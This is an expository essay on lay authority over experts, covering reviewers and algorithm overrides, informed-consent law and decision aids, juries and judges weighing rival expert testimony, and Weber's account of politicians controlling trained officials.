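Unskilled reviewers do reject proposals, but they are worse at choosing which ones to reject. The original argument therefore depends on a false assumption, that a person who can't find a reason to reject will always approve. A more defensible claim is that the less competent a reviewer is, the less her approval depends on whether the proposal is good. Dratsch's results support this claim fairly well, and the comparison of students with doctors supports it weakly.

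A reviewer doesn't necessarily need the full skill of the person or machine whose work she reviews. An explanation she can check, or a reliable warning, can make up for some of the skill she lacks. But somebody has to be competent enough to supply the explanation or to know that the warning is reliable, and a reviewer with no competence can't tell when that help has failed.

No study here shows that competence is enough. The doctors in Chanda's study gave up correct answers, and skilled reviewers can still lack the time, evidence or authority to act. The Polish clerks lacked the authority when their managers prohibited overrides. Even a skilled reviewer with all three may do more harm than good if the machine is rarely wrong.

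An institution could give the power to override only to people who use it well, such as the tenth of bail judges who beat the algorithm. A court would first have to identify those judges. It could let every judge override for several years and accept the mistakes, or ask each judge to record a decision before seeing the recommendation and later check whose decisions were better.

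## Informed consent: patients who decide without medical training

Informed consent is the rule that a doctor must explain a treatment and get the patient's agreement before giving it. It is the most developed case of authority held by people without expertise. Hospitals don't ask patients to prove that they choose well before letting them refuse an operation. A patient who knows nothing about surgery can overrule a surgeon, even if she will die as a result, whereas a court might one day require bail judges to earn the power to overrule an algorithm. Much of the law on informed consent concerns what patients need from their doctors.

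### Who decides what the patient hears

In 1959, Dr William Spence operated on the spine of Jerry Canterbury, a 19-year-old FBI typist with back pain. Spence did not mention that about 1% of these operations lead to paralysis. When Canterbury's mother asked whether the operation was serious, Spence told her it was no more serious than any other. She signed a consent form after the operation, when she reached Washington. The next day Canterbury fell from his hospital bed, and within hours he could not move his legs. He still needed crutches when the case came to trial nine years later. Spence testified that doctors should not tell patients about the risk, because it might put them off surgery they need.

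In *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972), the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit rejected the test most American courts then used, which asked whether doctors customarily disclosed such a risk. The judges doubted that any real custom existed, and they thought a standard set by doctors would leave disclosure decisions to doctors alone. Under their own test, a doctor has to disclose a risk if a reasonable person in the patient's position would be likely to consider it significant when deciding about treatment. A court still needs medical witnesses to say what the risks are, but a jury can judge without them whether a risk would matter to a patient. This distinction is close to the one Veatch drew a year later between technical knowledge and value judgments.

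A patient may refuse treatment for any reason, but to win damages under the ruling she has to show that a prudent person in her position would have refused if the doctor had disclosed the risk. The judges worried that any injured patient would sincerely believe he would have refused. Canterbury himself lost his second trial. According to AORN's *Inspiration of Informed Consent Dead at 78*, the jury held it against him that he had agreed to another operation after the first left him partly paralysed.

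British courts kept a doctors' standard for longer, asking whether a responsible body of medical opinion would accept the doctor's silence as proper. The UK Supreme Court ended this test in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015). Nadine Montgomery, who had diabetes and was just over five feet tall, was expecting a large baby. Diabetic mothers had a 9–10% risk that the baby's shoulders would get stuck during birth. Her obstetrician did not tell her this, partly because serious injury to the baby was rare even when the shoulders got stuck. The obstetrician also believed that women who knew of the risk would ask for a caesarean, which she thought was not in their interests. The baby's shoulders did get stuck. It took 12 minutes to deliver him, and the lack of oxygen caused cerebral palsy.

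The judges adopted a test much like the American one and added that a doctor must disclose a risk if she should know that this particular patient would care about it. They took this requirement from an Australian case in which a patient who was already blind in one eye risked going blind in the other.

Mrs Montgomery had formal authority over the decision, since she would have got a caesarean if she had asked for one. But her obstetrician had the real authority, because she withheld the one fact that she expected to change Mrs Montgomery's mind. Aghion and Tirole's model predicts this behaviour from a well-informed adviser whose aims differ from the decision-maker's. Unlike the hospital director buying a scanner, patients rarely know which document to ask for, so the law requires the doctor to volunteer the information.

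The patient's authority has limits. Doctors may treat an unconscious patient in an emergency, and may withhold information about a risk if telling her would seriously damage her health. They may not withhold it because she might choose badly. Lady Hale, one of the judges, added that a patient cannot force a doctor to offer treatment that the doctor considers futile or inappropriate. The patient has what Montesquieu called a power of rejecting, and can choose among the treatments offered.

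### Four abilities, none of them medical

A patient has this authority only if she has decision-making capacity. The psychiatrist Paul Appelbaum and the psychologist Thomas Grisso, whose account is a standard one in American medicine, divide capacity into four abilities:

- **Understanding.** She can grasp what the doctor tells her and repeat it in her own words.
- **Appreciation.** She recognises that it applies to her. A man who can recite the dangers of gangrene but insists that his own blackened foot is healthy lacks this ability.
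- **Reasoning.** She can compare the options in the light of what she wants.
- **Expressing a choice.** She can say what she has decided and keep to it long enough for somebody to act on it.

Someone who left school at 14 may have all of these abilities, and a surgeon may lose them during a high fever. Understanding comes closest to medical competence, but it only requires the patient to follow the doctor's explanation, not to supply or check the facts.

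Capacity is also a threshold, so a retired cancer specialist has no more right to decide about her own tumour than a bus driver has to decide about his. If doctors treated disagreement as a sign of incapacity, patients would have authority only when they agreed with the doctor. Against this, Lady Hale wrote that the profession must respect a competent woman's choice "whatever medical opinion may say".

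### Surgery or monitoring for early prostate cancer

Doctors call the usual procedure shared decision-making. The General Medical Council, which regulates British doctors, described the steps in guidance that the UK Supreme Court quoted:

1. The doctor explains the options, including no treatment, with the benefits and risks of each.
2. The doctor may recommend one, but must not press the patient to accept it.
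3. The patient weighs the options, along with anything non-medical that matters to her.
4. The patient decides whether to accept any of them, and which.

Suppose a blood test leads doctors to find a small cancer in a man's prostate. The best long-term evidence on his options comes from ProtecT, a British trial that randomly assigned 1,643 men to surgery, radiotherapy or active monitoring (regular checks, with treatment if the cancer seems to be progressing). *Fifteen-Year Outcomes after Monitoring, Surgery, or Radiotherapy for Prostate Cancer*, by Hamdy, Donovan and colleagues, reports what happened to them. The table also includes the men's own reports of urinary leakage.

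| | Monitoring | Surgery | Radiotherapy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Died of prostate cancer within about 15 years** | 3.1% | 2.2% | 2.9% |
| **Cancer spread to other parts of the body** | 9.4% | 4.7% | 5.0% |
| **Needed pads for leakage, 7 to 12 years on** | 9–11% | 18–24% | 3–8% |

The doctor has to supply these figures and explain their limitations. The differences in deaths could easily be due to chance. The table makes radiotherapy look better than surgery but leaves out the treatments' different effects on bowel and sexual function. Many of the men assigned to monitoring later had surgery or radiotherapy, so the monitoring group's results describe men who start with monitoring, not men who are never treated. *From Radical Treatment to Structured Active Surveillance*, a 2026 review, adds that over a third of the participants had intermediate- or high-risk cancer. The trial also began without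 today's MRI-based assessment, so a man with a confirmed low-risk tumour can't use the table to judge his own chances, and he would be unlikely to work that out for himself.

The patient has to judge how bad each outcome would be for him, because a urologist can't tell him how much he ought to mind it. Among 100 men who choose surgery, about 5 fewer will have their cancer spread than among 100 who start with monitoring, but roughly 9 to 13 more will need pads for leaking urine. If nothing else differed, surgery would be the better choice for a man who thinks the spread of his cancer would be more than two or three times as bad as lasting leakage. Most men would probably say it is far worse than that. But they also have to consider their sex lives, the operation itself and the small difference in deaths. A man of 75 with a weak heart may reasonably choose differently from a healthy man of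 55.

The doctor can still steer the choice without saying anything false. "Surgery halves the risk that your cancer will spread" and "surgery prevents it from spreading in about 5 men out of 100" describe the same result, but the first sounds much more like a reason to operate. A patient who hears only one of them makes the final decision but may not have much real authority over it.

### How much patients take in

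Patients often don't absorb what doctors tell them. *Participants’ understanding of informed consent in clinical trials over three decades* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2015) pooled 103 studies of people who had joined a clinical trial or enrolled their children in one.

| What participants understood | Share |
|---|---|
| **That they could withdraw at any time** | 75.8% |
| **That taking part was voluntary** | 74.7% |
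| **The potential risks and side effects** | 67.0% |
| **At least one specific risk, which they could name** | 54.9% |
| **Randomisation (that chance decided their treatment)** | 52.1% |

Patients' understanding had not improved in 30 years. *The reality of informed consent* (Pietrzykowski and Smilowska, 2021) reviewed later research and also found that understanding was limited.

These figures may overstate the problem for ordinary patients, who don't have to understand randomisation or placebos to decide about an operation. Some researchers also questioned participants long after they had signed (in one American study, five years after the trial), so part of the apparent misunderstanding is forgetting. Still, nearly half of the participants couldn't name a single risk of the trial they had agreed to join.

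Better explanations help patients understand their choices. Decision aids are leaflets, videos or websites that set out the options and help people work out what matters most to them. Stacey, Lewis and colleagues reviewed 209 randomised trials of these aids, with 107,698 participants, in *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (2024), published by Cochrane, a network that reviews medical evidence. People who used an aid scored about 12 points higher on a 100-point knowledge scale than people who had usual care, and were nearly twice as likely to have an accurate idea of the risks. They were no more or less likely to regret their decisions.

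It is less certain that the aids led to better choices. People who used them were 75% more likely to make a choice that matched their informed values, but that figure comes from only 21 of the 209 trials, so Cochrane's *Patient decision aids to help people who are facing decisions* expresses only moderate confidence in it. Some of the gain may just reflect better knowledge, because the measure concerns informed values. NZ Doctor notes that no trial measured health outcomes linked to patients' preferences.

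More knowledge doesn't always change what people choose. *Decision Aids for Prostate Cancer Screening Choice* pooled 19 trials with 12,781 men and found that the aids may increase knowledge but probably have little or no effect on whether men have the test. That isn't necessarily a failure, because a man who learns that screening can lead to unnecessary treatment may still want it, and he may have been right about what he wanted from the start. The result makes it harder to argue that patients need expert-level knowledge to choose well.

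### Signatures, reluctant patients and honest doctors

One objection is that consent is a ritual. Mrs Canterbury signed the consent form after the surgeon had finished, and plenty of patients sign without reading. The judges in *Montgomery* agreed that routinely demanding a signature isn't enough, and neither is "bombarding the patient with technical information". The doctor has to have a conversation that leaves the patient able to decide. But patients can usually enforce this duty only after something has gone wrong. In *Canterbury*, the D.C. Circuit held that an undisclosed risk has no legal consequence unless it materialises and causes harm, so a doctor who rushes everyone through the form may never face a claim.

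Whether a patient's consent is a rubber stamp depends on what is wrong with the proposal. Most patients will agree to the wrong implant as readily as to the right one, so they have to rely on licensing, the surgeon's colleagues and malpractice law to protect them from that kind of mistake. But a technically sound operation can still be wrong for the patient, as when it puts a pianist's hand at risk to cure a minor ache. She can recognise that as soon as she knows the risk. To test whether consent works, researchers could describe treatments that conflict with what patients have said they want and count how many patients refuse, rather than test whether patients can spot a wrong implant, which is the surgeon's job.

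Doctors also object that they don't have time for these discussions. The Supreme Court replied that hurried doctors are the ones who most need a legal duty to stop and talk. The extra time may be modest. Using a decision aid during the consultation added 1.5 minutes on average in the eight studies that measured it, though a full discussion could take longer.

In *The Practice of Autonomy* (1998), the law professor Carl Schneider argued that many patients want to know what is happening to them but would rather not make the decision, especially when they are old or very ill. He thought that ethicists who treat deciding as a duty were imposing their own ideal on these patients. The law already lets a patient tell her doctor that she doesn't want to hear the risks. If she says "do whatever you think best" and can still change her mind, she is using her authority much as Dahl's elected government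 does when it lets a general run a campaign.

Some patients may be reluctant to decide only because nobody has explained the choice to them. In the trials that Stacey and colleagues reviewed, people given a decision aid were 28% less likely to leave the decision to the clinician. This suggests that decision aids can overcome some reluctance, but most of the people who would have left the decision to the clinician without one still did so with one, which supports Schneider.

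The philosopher Onora O'Neill thinks people expect too much of consent. Nobody can consent to every detail of a treatment, because nobody understands them all. In her view, consent matters because it assures patients that no one is deceiving or coercing them. Patients should therefore be able to control how much information they receive and to withdraw their consent.

By O'Neill's standard, someone can validly agree to join a trial without being able to explain randomisation, so most of the comprehension figures become less alarming. But the standard makes it more alarming that about a quarter of participants didn't understand that they could leave, because someone who believes she has to stay has lost the protection O'Neill cares about most.

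O'Neill's account also explains what was wrong in Mrs Montgomery's case, since withholding a fact from a patient because it would change her mind is close to deceiving her. The account works less well when an honest doctor explains things badly. His patient may accept an operation she would have refused if she had understood him, even though nobody lied to her or pressured her. The legal test works better here because it requires the doctor to take reasonable care to make the patient aware of the risks that matter to her. She needs to understand those risks, but not the medicine behind them.

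### Predicting what a patient would choose

When a patient is unconscious and has left no instructions, a relative usually tries to decide as the patient would have, but relatives often guess wrong and find the responsibility very stressful. In 2014, Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a patient preference predictor. As *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* explains, it would use large surveys to estimate what a patient would want from characteristics such as age, religion and education. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* sets out the common objection that such decisions should reflect the patient's own values, not statistics about people who resemble her.

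To meet that objection, *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) proposed training a language model on data about the individual patient. Nobody has yet tested a full version. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026), by the same group, cites an early prototype that uses somewhat different methods and was right up to 70.6% of the time, which is similar to or slightly better than typical estimates of relatives' accuracy. Two of the proposal's earlier critics helped to develop it. Critics also note that language models can change their answers when someone rewords a question more politely.

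Predictions are also hard to check, because the patient can't confirm them. Researchers can ask healthy people what they would want in an imagined illness and compare the predictions with their answers, as they already do to test relatives' predictions. But people may feel differently once they are ill, so a system could score well on this test and still be wrong about what patients want.

A good predictor would be competent at judging what the patient wants, but this wouldn't give it the right to decide. Earp and colleagues intend it to support relatives. A wife may know that her husband would refuse an operation, but while he is able to decide, the surgeon still has to ask him. One suggestion from the debate keeps the decision with the patient by having the predictor draft her advance instructions, which she corrects and approves while she still has capacity. But if she signs the draft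 without reading it, it is no better than an unread consent form.

### When the decision maker is a public body

Four conditions make it reasonable to let patients decide without medical training. The patient has to live with the result. She can refuse without showing any expertise. Her doctor has a legal duty to treat her carefully and tell her what matters. And the choice depends heavily on her values, which she usually knows better than anyone else.

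The last condition holds fairly well when a city council has to decide, on its engineers' advice, whether to raise a flood wall. The engineers can estimate how often each height of wall would fail, but the residents have to decide how much safety is worth the money and the lost view of the river. The case for patients' authority gives a public body much less support when a decision depends mostly on facts, as with the general's warning about fuel.

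Councillors voting on a flood wall have a weaker personal stake than a patient, who feels the effects of her own choice directly. Some councillors may live on a hill, and those who vote against the wall may have left office before the flood. Voters can punish them, but have to wait for an election to do it.

Refusal works quite differently for a patient than for the council, because a patient who refuses surgery bears most of the consequences herself. If the council refuses to build the wall, it leaves other people exposed, and if it agrees, a household that hates the wall can't opt out. A patient needn't justify her refusal to anyone, but the people the wall would protect can fairly demand the council's reasons, and they would have good grounds for complaint if the only reason was that the councillors disliked engineers.

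The adviser's duty is the condition a government could most easily copy. Engineers owe professional duties to the council, but they may work for the firm that hopes to build the wall. The council could require them to disclose any risk a reasonable councillor would probably find significant, and the realistic alternatives, including doing nothing. Feaver asks much the same of generals. Disclosure wouldn't enable the councillors to tell whether the flood estimates were right, just as patients usually can't tell whether their surgeon's figures are right. The council could pay a second firm to check the estimates, as a patient can ask for a second opinion, but if the two firms disagreed, the councillors would have to decide which one to believe.

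## Judges and juries who must choose between experts

Courts often face the councillors' difficulty, because each side in a trial hires its own experts, who tend to disagree. Trials need experts because jurors lack their knowledge, but the jurors must still decide which expert is right. In 1901 Learned Hand, a young lawyer who later became one of America's most admired judges, asked how a jury can judge between two statements when each rests on experience that the jurors don't have.

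A juror can't rubber-stamp the conclusions of two experts who contradict each other, but her choice between them may have nothing to do with which one is right. The oath and cross-examination are meant to help her choose, but the legal scholar Michael Saks (2023) thinks that falling back on a witness's "credibility" is "more of an illusion than a solution".

Hand pointed out that courts had once picked jurors who already knew the trade in question, or called in skilled people to advise the court. He thought there were good historical reasons why witnesses hired by the two sides had replaced these methods, but that those reasons did not justify keeping the system.

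### Deference or education

In 1993 the legal scholars Ronald Allen and Joseph Miller described the choice as deference or education. A court can let jurors accept an expert's conclusion on trust, or it can require the expert to teach them enough to reach their own. Jurors who defer keep only formal authority, because the expert in effect makes the decision. If the teaching works, jurors become competent to judge the question in front of them, though not to do the expert's job.

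*Expertise and the Daubert Decision* accepts that jurors would need months of instruction in some cases, but argues that it is hard to find a case they could never learn to understand. It questions why science should be treated differently, since some cases that involve no science also need months of instruction, and courts don't tell those jurors to defer to an outsider.

Deference has a problem of its own when there are two experts, because a juror has to choose one before she can defer to anybody. Brewer, in *Scientific expert testimony and intellectual due process*, imagines mathematicians who disagree about whether Andrew Wiles really proved Fermat's Last Theorem, and a panel of twelve non-mathematicians who settle the matter by vote. He thinks American courts come disturbingly close to this. His argument runs as follows:

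1. To choose between rival scientists for a good reason, a person has to understand the aims and methods of science.
2. Most judges and jurors don't, so they go by credentials, reputation and demeanour.
3. Their choice is therefore "epistemically arbitrary", meaning that they have no adequate reason to think it correct.
4. A verdict that depends heavily on such a choice is often arbitrary too, and so is not legally justified.

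Brewer calls the principle behind the last step "intellectual due process." He presents it as an emerging part of the rule of law, not as a rule that courts already enforce.

Brewer's argument challenges Estlund's view that a verdict binds the jailer because trials tend to do better than chance. If jurors choose between scientists arbitrarily, trials that depend on science may not do better than chance. But jurors can choose better than chance even if they can't properly justify their choice. Suppose that jurors who went by credentials picked the right expert 70% of the time. That would probably satisfy Estlund but not Brewer, so a lot depends on how reliably signs such as credentials identify the right expert.

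### Five kinds of evidence and one cartridge case

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, is more hopeful than Brewer. He asks whether novices can have good reasons to trust one expert over another while remaining novices, and lists five possible sources of such reasons: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, and the experts' credentials, interests, and track records.

Suppose the police find a cartridge case at a murder scene. A firearms examiner testifies that it came from the defendant's gun, to the practical exclusion of every other gun in the world. A scientist hired by the defence replies that nobody can justify such certainty. According to *Overcoming Judicial Innumeracy* (Faigman, 2025), examiners routinely make this kind of claim, but research doesn't support it. A juror must choose between the two experts using only what she hears in court.

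The juror could start with the arguments. To judge them directly, she would have to know whether the marks are as distinctive as the examiner claims, and how strongly they point to one gun. Goldman thinks she might still learn something indirectly from how the debate goes. If one expert answers every objection and the other answers none, the first probably knows more. Here, though, both would have answers. The examiner could mention the thousands of cartridge cases she has compared, and the scientist could reply that the examiner rarely found out whether she was right. The juror can't tell whose reply succeeded. A quick, smooth reply is an even weaker sign of expertise, since lawyers coach their witnesses. Goldman cites Brewer's warning that demeanour is least trustworthy where people can be paid well for it, as they can in adversarial courts.

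The prosecution might then call a second examiner who agrees with the first. Goldman uses probability theory to work out how much this should add. Let H be the hypothesis that the defendant's gun fired the cartridge, X the first examiner's belief in H, and Y the second examiner's. The strength of their combined testimony is:

[P(X | H) ÷ P(X | not H)] × [P(Y | X and H) ÷ P(Y | X and not H)]

The second bracket equals 1 if the second examiner is just as likely to agree with a colleague who is wrong as with one who is right. In that case her agreement adds no evidence, however reliable she is. The figures below are only illustrative, and are based on a first examiner who reports a match 90% of the time when it is the right gun and 10% of the time when it isn't, and a juror who starts out thinking the two possibilities equally likely.

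| Second examiner | Agrees if the first is right | Agrees if the first is wrong | Chance that it is the right gun |
|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | – | – | 90% |
| **Goes along with her colleague** | 95% | 95% | 90% |
| **Checks some of the work** | 95% | 60% | 93% |
| **Works independently** | 90% | 10% | 99% |

All three second examiners would give the jury the same testimony. To know which row describes her case, the juror has to know how the laboratory works, and she may not hear about that. Counting the witnesses on each side doesn't help her either, because the lawyers decided how many to call.

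Goldman argues that credentials are also a form of agreement, because the people who award them certify that someone has mastered the methods they consider fundamental. The examiner's certificate therefore shows that she follows her profession's methods, but not that they work. The opposing expert may have a doctorate but never have compared two cartridges. The juror would have to decide which qualification matters more, which is a large part of what the two experts disagree about.

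Information about an expert's interests is often easier to get. Goldman cites a 1999 review of economic analyses of cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Some of that gap could arise without bias, for example if companies mostly pay for studies of their most promising drugs. In the murder trial, though, both experts have something to gain, since the examiner may work for a police laboratory and the defence is paying the scientist. Goldman also worries about biases that a whole field shares. If firearms examiners in general exaggerate how strong their evidence is, perhaps to protect their funding and standing, even independent colleagues will repeat the exaggeration.

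Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence, because anybody may later be able to check a claim that only experts can judge today. Few people in 2001 could have worked out whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see. Similarly, a car owner can tell whether a mechanic's repair worked. But nobody gets to see which gun fired a cartridge at a crime scene, and a conviction doesn't settle the question, because the examiner's testimony may have caused it. A laboratory could test the examiner on cartridges from known guns, much as an employer might plant errors for a reviewer to find, and count both her false matches and the true matches she misses. Jurors can't obtain such a record themselves, as Goldman concedes, so they depend on the lawyers to bring it up.

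Jurors struggle to choose between experts partly because they lack training and partly because they see only the evidence the two sides choose to show them. A journalist who knew no more about guns than they do could spend a month asking how the laboratory checks its work.

In *The Consensus Rule*, Cheng proposes that courts ask whether the scientific community believes a drug causes a disease, rather than decide for themselves whether it does. Laypeople can answer that question more reliably, at least when a recognised community has studied the matter. The rule is less helpful with the cartridge case, because the parties can dispute which community is relevant. The prosecution probably wins the point if the court chooses firearms examiners, but probably loses it if the court chooses scientists who study how reliable forensic methods are.

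### What the Daubert ruling asks of judges

American judges decide which experts a jury may hear. From 1923 the leading test was whether the expert's method had won general acceptance in its field. The Supreme Court replaced that test for federal courts in 1993, in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, a case about whether the morning-sickness drug Bendectin had caused birth defects. Judges now have to make sure that scientific testimony is relevant and valid, and the Court suggested some questions to ask about the method behind it:

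- Can scientists test it, and have they done so adequately?
- How often does it give the wrong answer?
- Have other scientists reviewed it for publication?
- Do adequate standards control how people use it?
- Do specialists in the field generally accept it?

This gives judges what Montesquieu called a power of rejecting. It moves authority from twelve jurors without scientific training to one judge, who usually has none either. Faigman notes that graduates in science, technology, engineering and mathematics made up only 6.6% of applicants to American law schools in 2023. Chief Justice Rehnquist objected at the time that the ruling would turn judges into "amateur scientists".

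When the Bendectin case went back to the appeals court, Judge Alex Kozinski and his colleagues had to decide it even though they were, in his words, "largely untrained in science and certainly no match for any of the witnesses". According to *Peer Review and Publication* (Haack, 2007), Kozinski accepted that publication doesn't guarantee sound research, but treated it as a significant sign that the work meets minimal scientific standards. None of the families' experts had published their work on Bendectin, and the families lost without a trial. Peer review is agreement from other experts, the second of Goldman's sources, so the judges relied on the same kind of indirect evidence as a juror would.

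*Asking the gatekeepers* (Gatowski, Dobbin and colleagues, 2001) surveyed 400 state judges chosen to represent state courts across the country. The judges overwhelmingly supported the gatekeeping role, but only 5% showed a clear understanding of falsifiability, the requirement that some possible observation could prove a scientific claim wrong. Only 4% clearly understood error rates. The judges gave more weight to general acceptance, which takes the least scientific knowledge to apply.

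The survey tested whether judges could explain the concepts, not whether they admitted bad evidence. A judge who can't define falsifiability might still distrust an examiner who says she is never wrong. The survey is also 25 years old. Still, a judge probably can't apply the error-rate question properly without understanding what an error rate is.

Faigman says that courts soon began to recite the Daubert factors without really applying them. The judiciary's rule-makers amended the federal evidence rule in 2000 to reflect the Daubert ruling. They amended it again in 2023 because many judges were still letting juries decide questions that the judges should have decided themselves.

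He and his co-authors would instead have judges decide scientific questions that reach beyond the case, and juries decide the rest. In the murder trial, the judge would rule on whether examiners can ever trace a cartridge to a single gun, and the jury would decide whether this examiner had done her comparison properly. This would spare jurors the hardest choice between experts and strengthen the case for closer review on appeal. Appeals courts now overturn these rulings only if the trial judge has abused her discretion, so two judges can reach opposite conclusions about the same science. Faigman objects that a weedkiller's risk of causing cancer is the same in Brooklyn as in Manhattan.

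### Training judges and finding neutral experts

One remedy is to teach judges more science. *Judges and Forensic Science Education* (2021) describes a national survey by the Center for Statistics and Applications in Forensic Evidence, in which judges with more extensive training were more likely to see themselves as gatekeepers and said they excluded more evidence. It also reports that judges tended to underestimate the error rates of most forensic methods, though much less than laypeople, lawyers and some forensic practitioners did.

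This is weak evidence for training, because the judges described their own behaviour and those who were already sceptical may have sought out more courses. Judges who excluded more evidence may also have excluded sound evidence. The finding on error rates does give some support to letting judges screen evidence before jurors hear it.

Hand preferred neutral experts who would advise the jury on general principles. Federal judges can already appoint their own experts, but Faigman says most avoid it because they are committed to the adversarial system. A neutral expert would remove the most obvious conflict of interest, though the judge would still need to know whom to appoint. If she chose badly, jurors might trust the court's expert more than either side's and have nobody to correct the mistake.

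As a compromise, Faigman co-founded JuriLytics, a company that arranged for academics to review the reports of each side's experts. A Mississippi trial court used it to get reviews of both sides' reports on auditing standards, causation and damages, and the state's supreme court later mentioned the service favourably. But many lawyers wanted feedback that supported their case, not an account of the science that might contradict it. Judges were wary of hiring a for-profit company, and the firm closed in 2020. Faigman's experience suggests that the people who pay for experts are the least interested in neutral advice. He now proposes a formal system of peer review for courts.

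Judges can also limit what an expert says instead of admitting or excluding all of the testimony. Writing in *Judicature*, Skene (2019) points out that the rules of evidence offer a range of tools for managing expert testimony. A judge might, for example, let the firearms examiner describe the similarities between two cartridges but not claim that only one gun could have produced them. The judge would still need to know how far the science supports the examiner's claims, but she wouldn't have to decide whether the whole field is sound.

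### Loper Bright and the expertise of agencies

For forty years, American judges also deferred to experts on the meaning of some laws. Under the 1984 *Chevron* ruling, courts accepted a federal agency's interpretation of an ambiguous law it administered, as long as the interpretation was reasonable. The U.S. Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Courts must now decide for themselves what a law means, and may not defer to an agency just because the wording is unclear.

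Faigman says that this shifted responsibility from technically proficient agencies to less proficient courts, which seems unwise on the basis of expertise alone. But Chief Justice Roberts wrote for the majority that agencies have no special competence in resolving ambiguities in statutes, whereas courts do, and that "Congress expects courts to handle technical statutory questions." Judges may still learn from an agency's reading of a statute, especially where it rests on facts within the agency's field, and they must still review the agency's findings of fact deferentially.

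In her dissent, Justice Kagan wrote that the majority had given itself "exclusive power over every open issue", however much expertise the issue required. One of her examples was a law on medicines that requires regulators to decide when a chain of amino acids counts as a "protein". She doubted that many judges would feel confident answering that. She also argued that agencies, unlike judges, answer to a president whom voters can remove.

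Both sides have a point about the protein case. What Congress meant by "protein" is a legal question, and chemists have no special authority on it. But if Congress meant whatever scientists mean, the answer depends on chemistry. If scientists draw the line in several places, someone has to choose one for a practical purpose, such as deciding which kind of licence a drug needs. Kagan's point about accountability is strongest there, because that choice is partly about policy.

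Courts have since used the power in technical fields. In January 2025 a federal appeals court struck down the Federal Communications Commission's net neutrality rules after deciding for itself that broadband is an "information service" under the law. The commission's expertise was an uncertain guide, since its answer had changed more than once as administrations changed. In May 2025, however, the Supreme Court told judges to defer substantially to an agency's environmental study of a proposed railway in Utah, because such studies depend on factual and policy judgments that Congress left to the agency. Two cases can't show how often judges now replace an agency's technical reading with a worse one. But a judge who has to decide what counts as a protein will need to learn the chemistry, most likely from the agency and the company suing it, and the two will probably disagree.

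## Weber's political dilettante and the trained official

A minister who wonders whether his department's figures are right may have nobody to ask but the department, whereas a judge who has to learn the chemistry of proteins can at least hear two sides. The German sociologist Max Weber thought that everyone who governs through professional officials is in roughly the minister's position. He made this argument in *Bureaucracy*, a chapter of *Economy and Society*, which he left unfinished when he died in 1920.

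The officials Weber had in mind work full time, follow written rules, keep files and have usually passed an examination in their specialism. The "political master" they serve needs no such training, so he is a dilettante, or amateur, dealing with experts. Weber thought this was true whether the master was a king, an elected president, a parliament, or a whole people with the power to hold referendums and dismiss officials.

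In a 1918 essay on parliament and government in Germany, included in his *Political Writings*, Weber accepted that a senior civil servant will know the department's business better than his minister, and thought this was right, but he didn't conclude that officials should rule. Governments need specialists to work out how to reach their goals, but choosing the goals isn't a matter of expertise. Veatch later said something similar about doctors. Weber also held officials and politicians to different standards. An official who thinks an order is wrong should object and then, if his superior insists, carry it out as though he agreed with it. A political leader who did the same would deserve contempt, because he ought to be willing to resign.

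The officials' advantage comes from secrecy as well as training. Weber accepted that diplomats and generals need some secrets, but he thought officials defended secrecy far beyond such cases. He thought they preferred a parliament that knew little and could therefore do little, as long as its ignorance suited their own interests. Admirals who want more ships, for example, have good reason to tell parliament about the enemy's fleet.

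### Frederick the Great and the constitutional king

Frederick the Great ruled Prussia from 1740 to 1786 with few legal limits on his power. He issued angry decrees to abolish serfdom, but according to Weber, officials ignored them as the passing ideas of a dilettante. To find out whether officials had carried out an order, Frederick had to ask other officials.

Weber drew a surprising conclusion about which rulers control their experts best:

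1. A ruler can correct his officials only if he finds out what they are doing.
2. An absolute monarch finds out only what his officials tell him.
3. A constitutional monarch also hears from public critics, whom the officials don't control.
4. So a constitutional monarch can often control officials better, although the law gives him less power.

Weber argued that a constitutional monarch may have more real authority than an absolute one, despite having less formal authority, but only if he agrees with some important part of society and has support in parliament. Otherwise he comes to depend on his prime minister, who heads the officials and sees everything before the king does.

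Weber's argument is better than his example. When Frederick ordered an end to serfdom in Pomerania in 1763, the noble landowners who lived off the serfs' labour protested, and he backed down because he needed the nobility to officer his army. Weber himself says that officials can completely block a monarch's will only if they belong to a class he feels he can't ignore. With better information, Frederick might have learned sooner that nothing was happening, but he would still have depended on the nobles for officers.

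### Experts under oath, open files and committee work

In Weber's time the German parliament, the Reichstag, could reject laws and refuse money, but it had no right to investigate. Weber called the result "negative politics". The government treated members as a nuisance and told them as little as it could, so they criticised it in ignorance. Officials had both technical expertise and information they gained through their work, and Weber thought that secrecy protected the second. Parliament needed a way to deal with each advantage.

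| Officials' advantage | What parliament needs |
|---|---|
| **Specialist knowledge, which comes from training** | Expert evidence under oath, before a commission that can also summon the officials responsible |
| **Official information, the facts that reach only the department** | Access to files, inspections on the spot, and witnesses under oath |
| **Secrecy, which keeps those facts inside the department** | A right of inquiry that a minority of members can use |

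Suppose the admirals say their submarines can starve an enemy into surrender within six months. An independent engineer could tell a commission how far a submarine can travel, but only the navy's records show how many are in dock for repairs. Commission members who heard the engineer but never saw the records could still be badly misled.

Experts are also easier to question when a rival expert is present. Kings used this method before parliaments did. Weber describes royal councils in which the responsible specialists submitted papers and the other members gave reasoned opinions, so that the ruler could use one expert to check another. Governments abandoned these councils when they needed quicker decisions. A parliamentary commission that hears outside experts alongside the department's officials would recover some of the benefit.

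Weber suggested that about 100 members, roughly a quarter of the Reichstag, should be able to force an inquiry, ask questions and submit a minority report. Otherwise a majority could refuse to hold an inquiry, or arrange it to avoid unwelcome conclusions. He didn't expect parliament to use the right often. Officials who know members can inspect their files have a reason to explain themselves beforehand.

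Weber expected committee work to train the politicians themselves. He claimed that every significant English leader had trained in committees and moved through several departments, and he wanted Germany to have full-time members of parliament with their own offices and staff. Committee work would teach a politician how departments work, which should help him ask better questions and notice evasive answers, even if it didn't make him a technical expert. But Weber's view of Westminster was too flattering, since the House of Commons didn't set up a full system of committees to shadow government departments until 1979.

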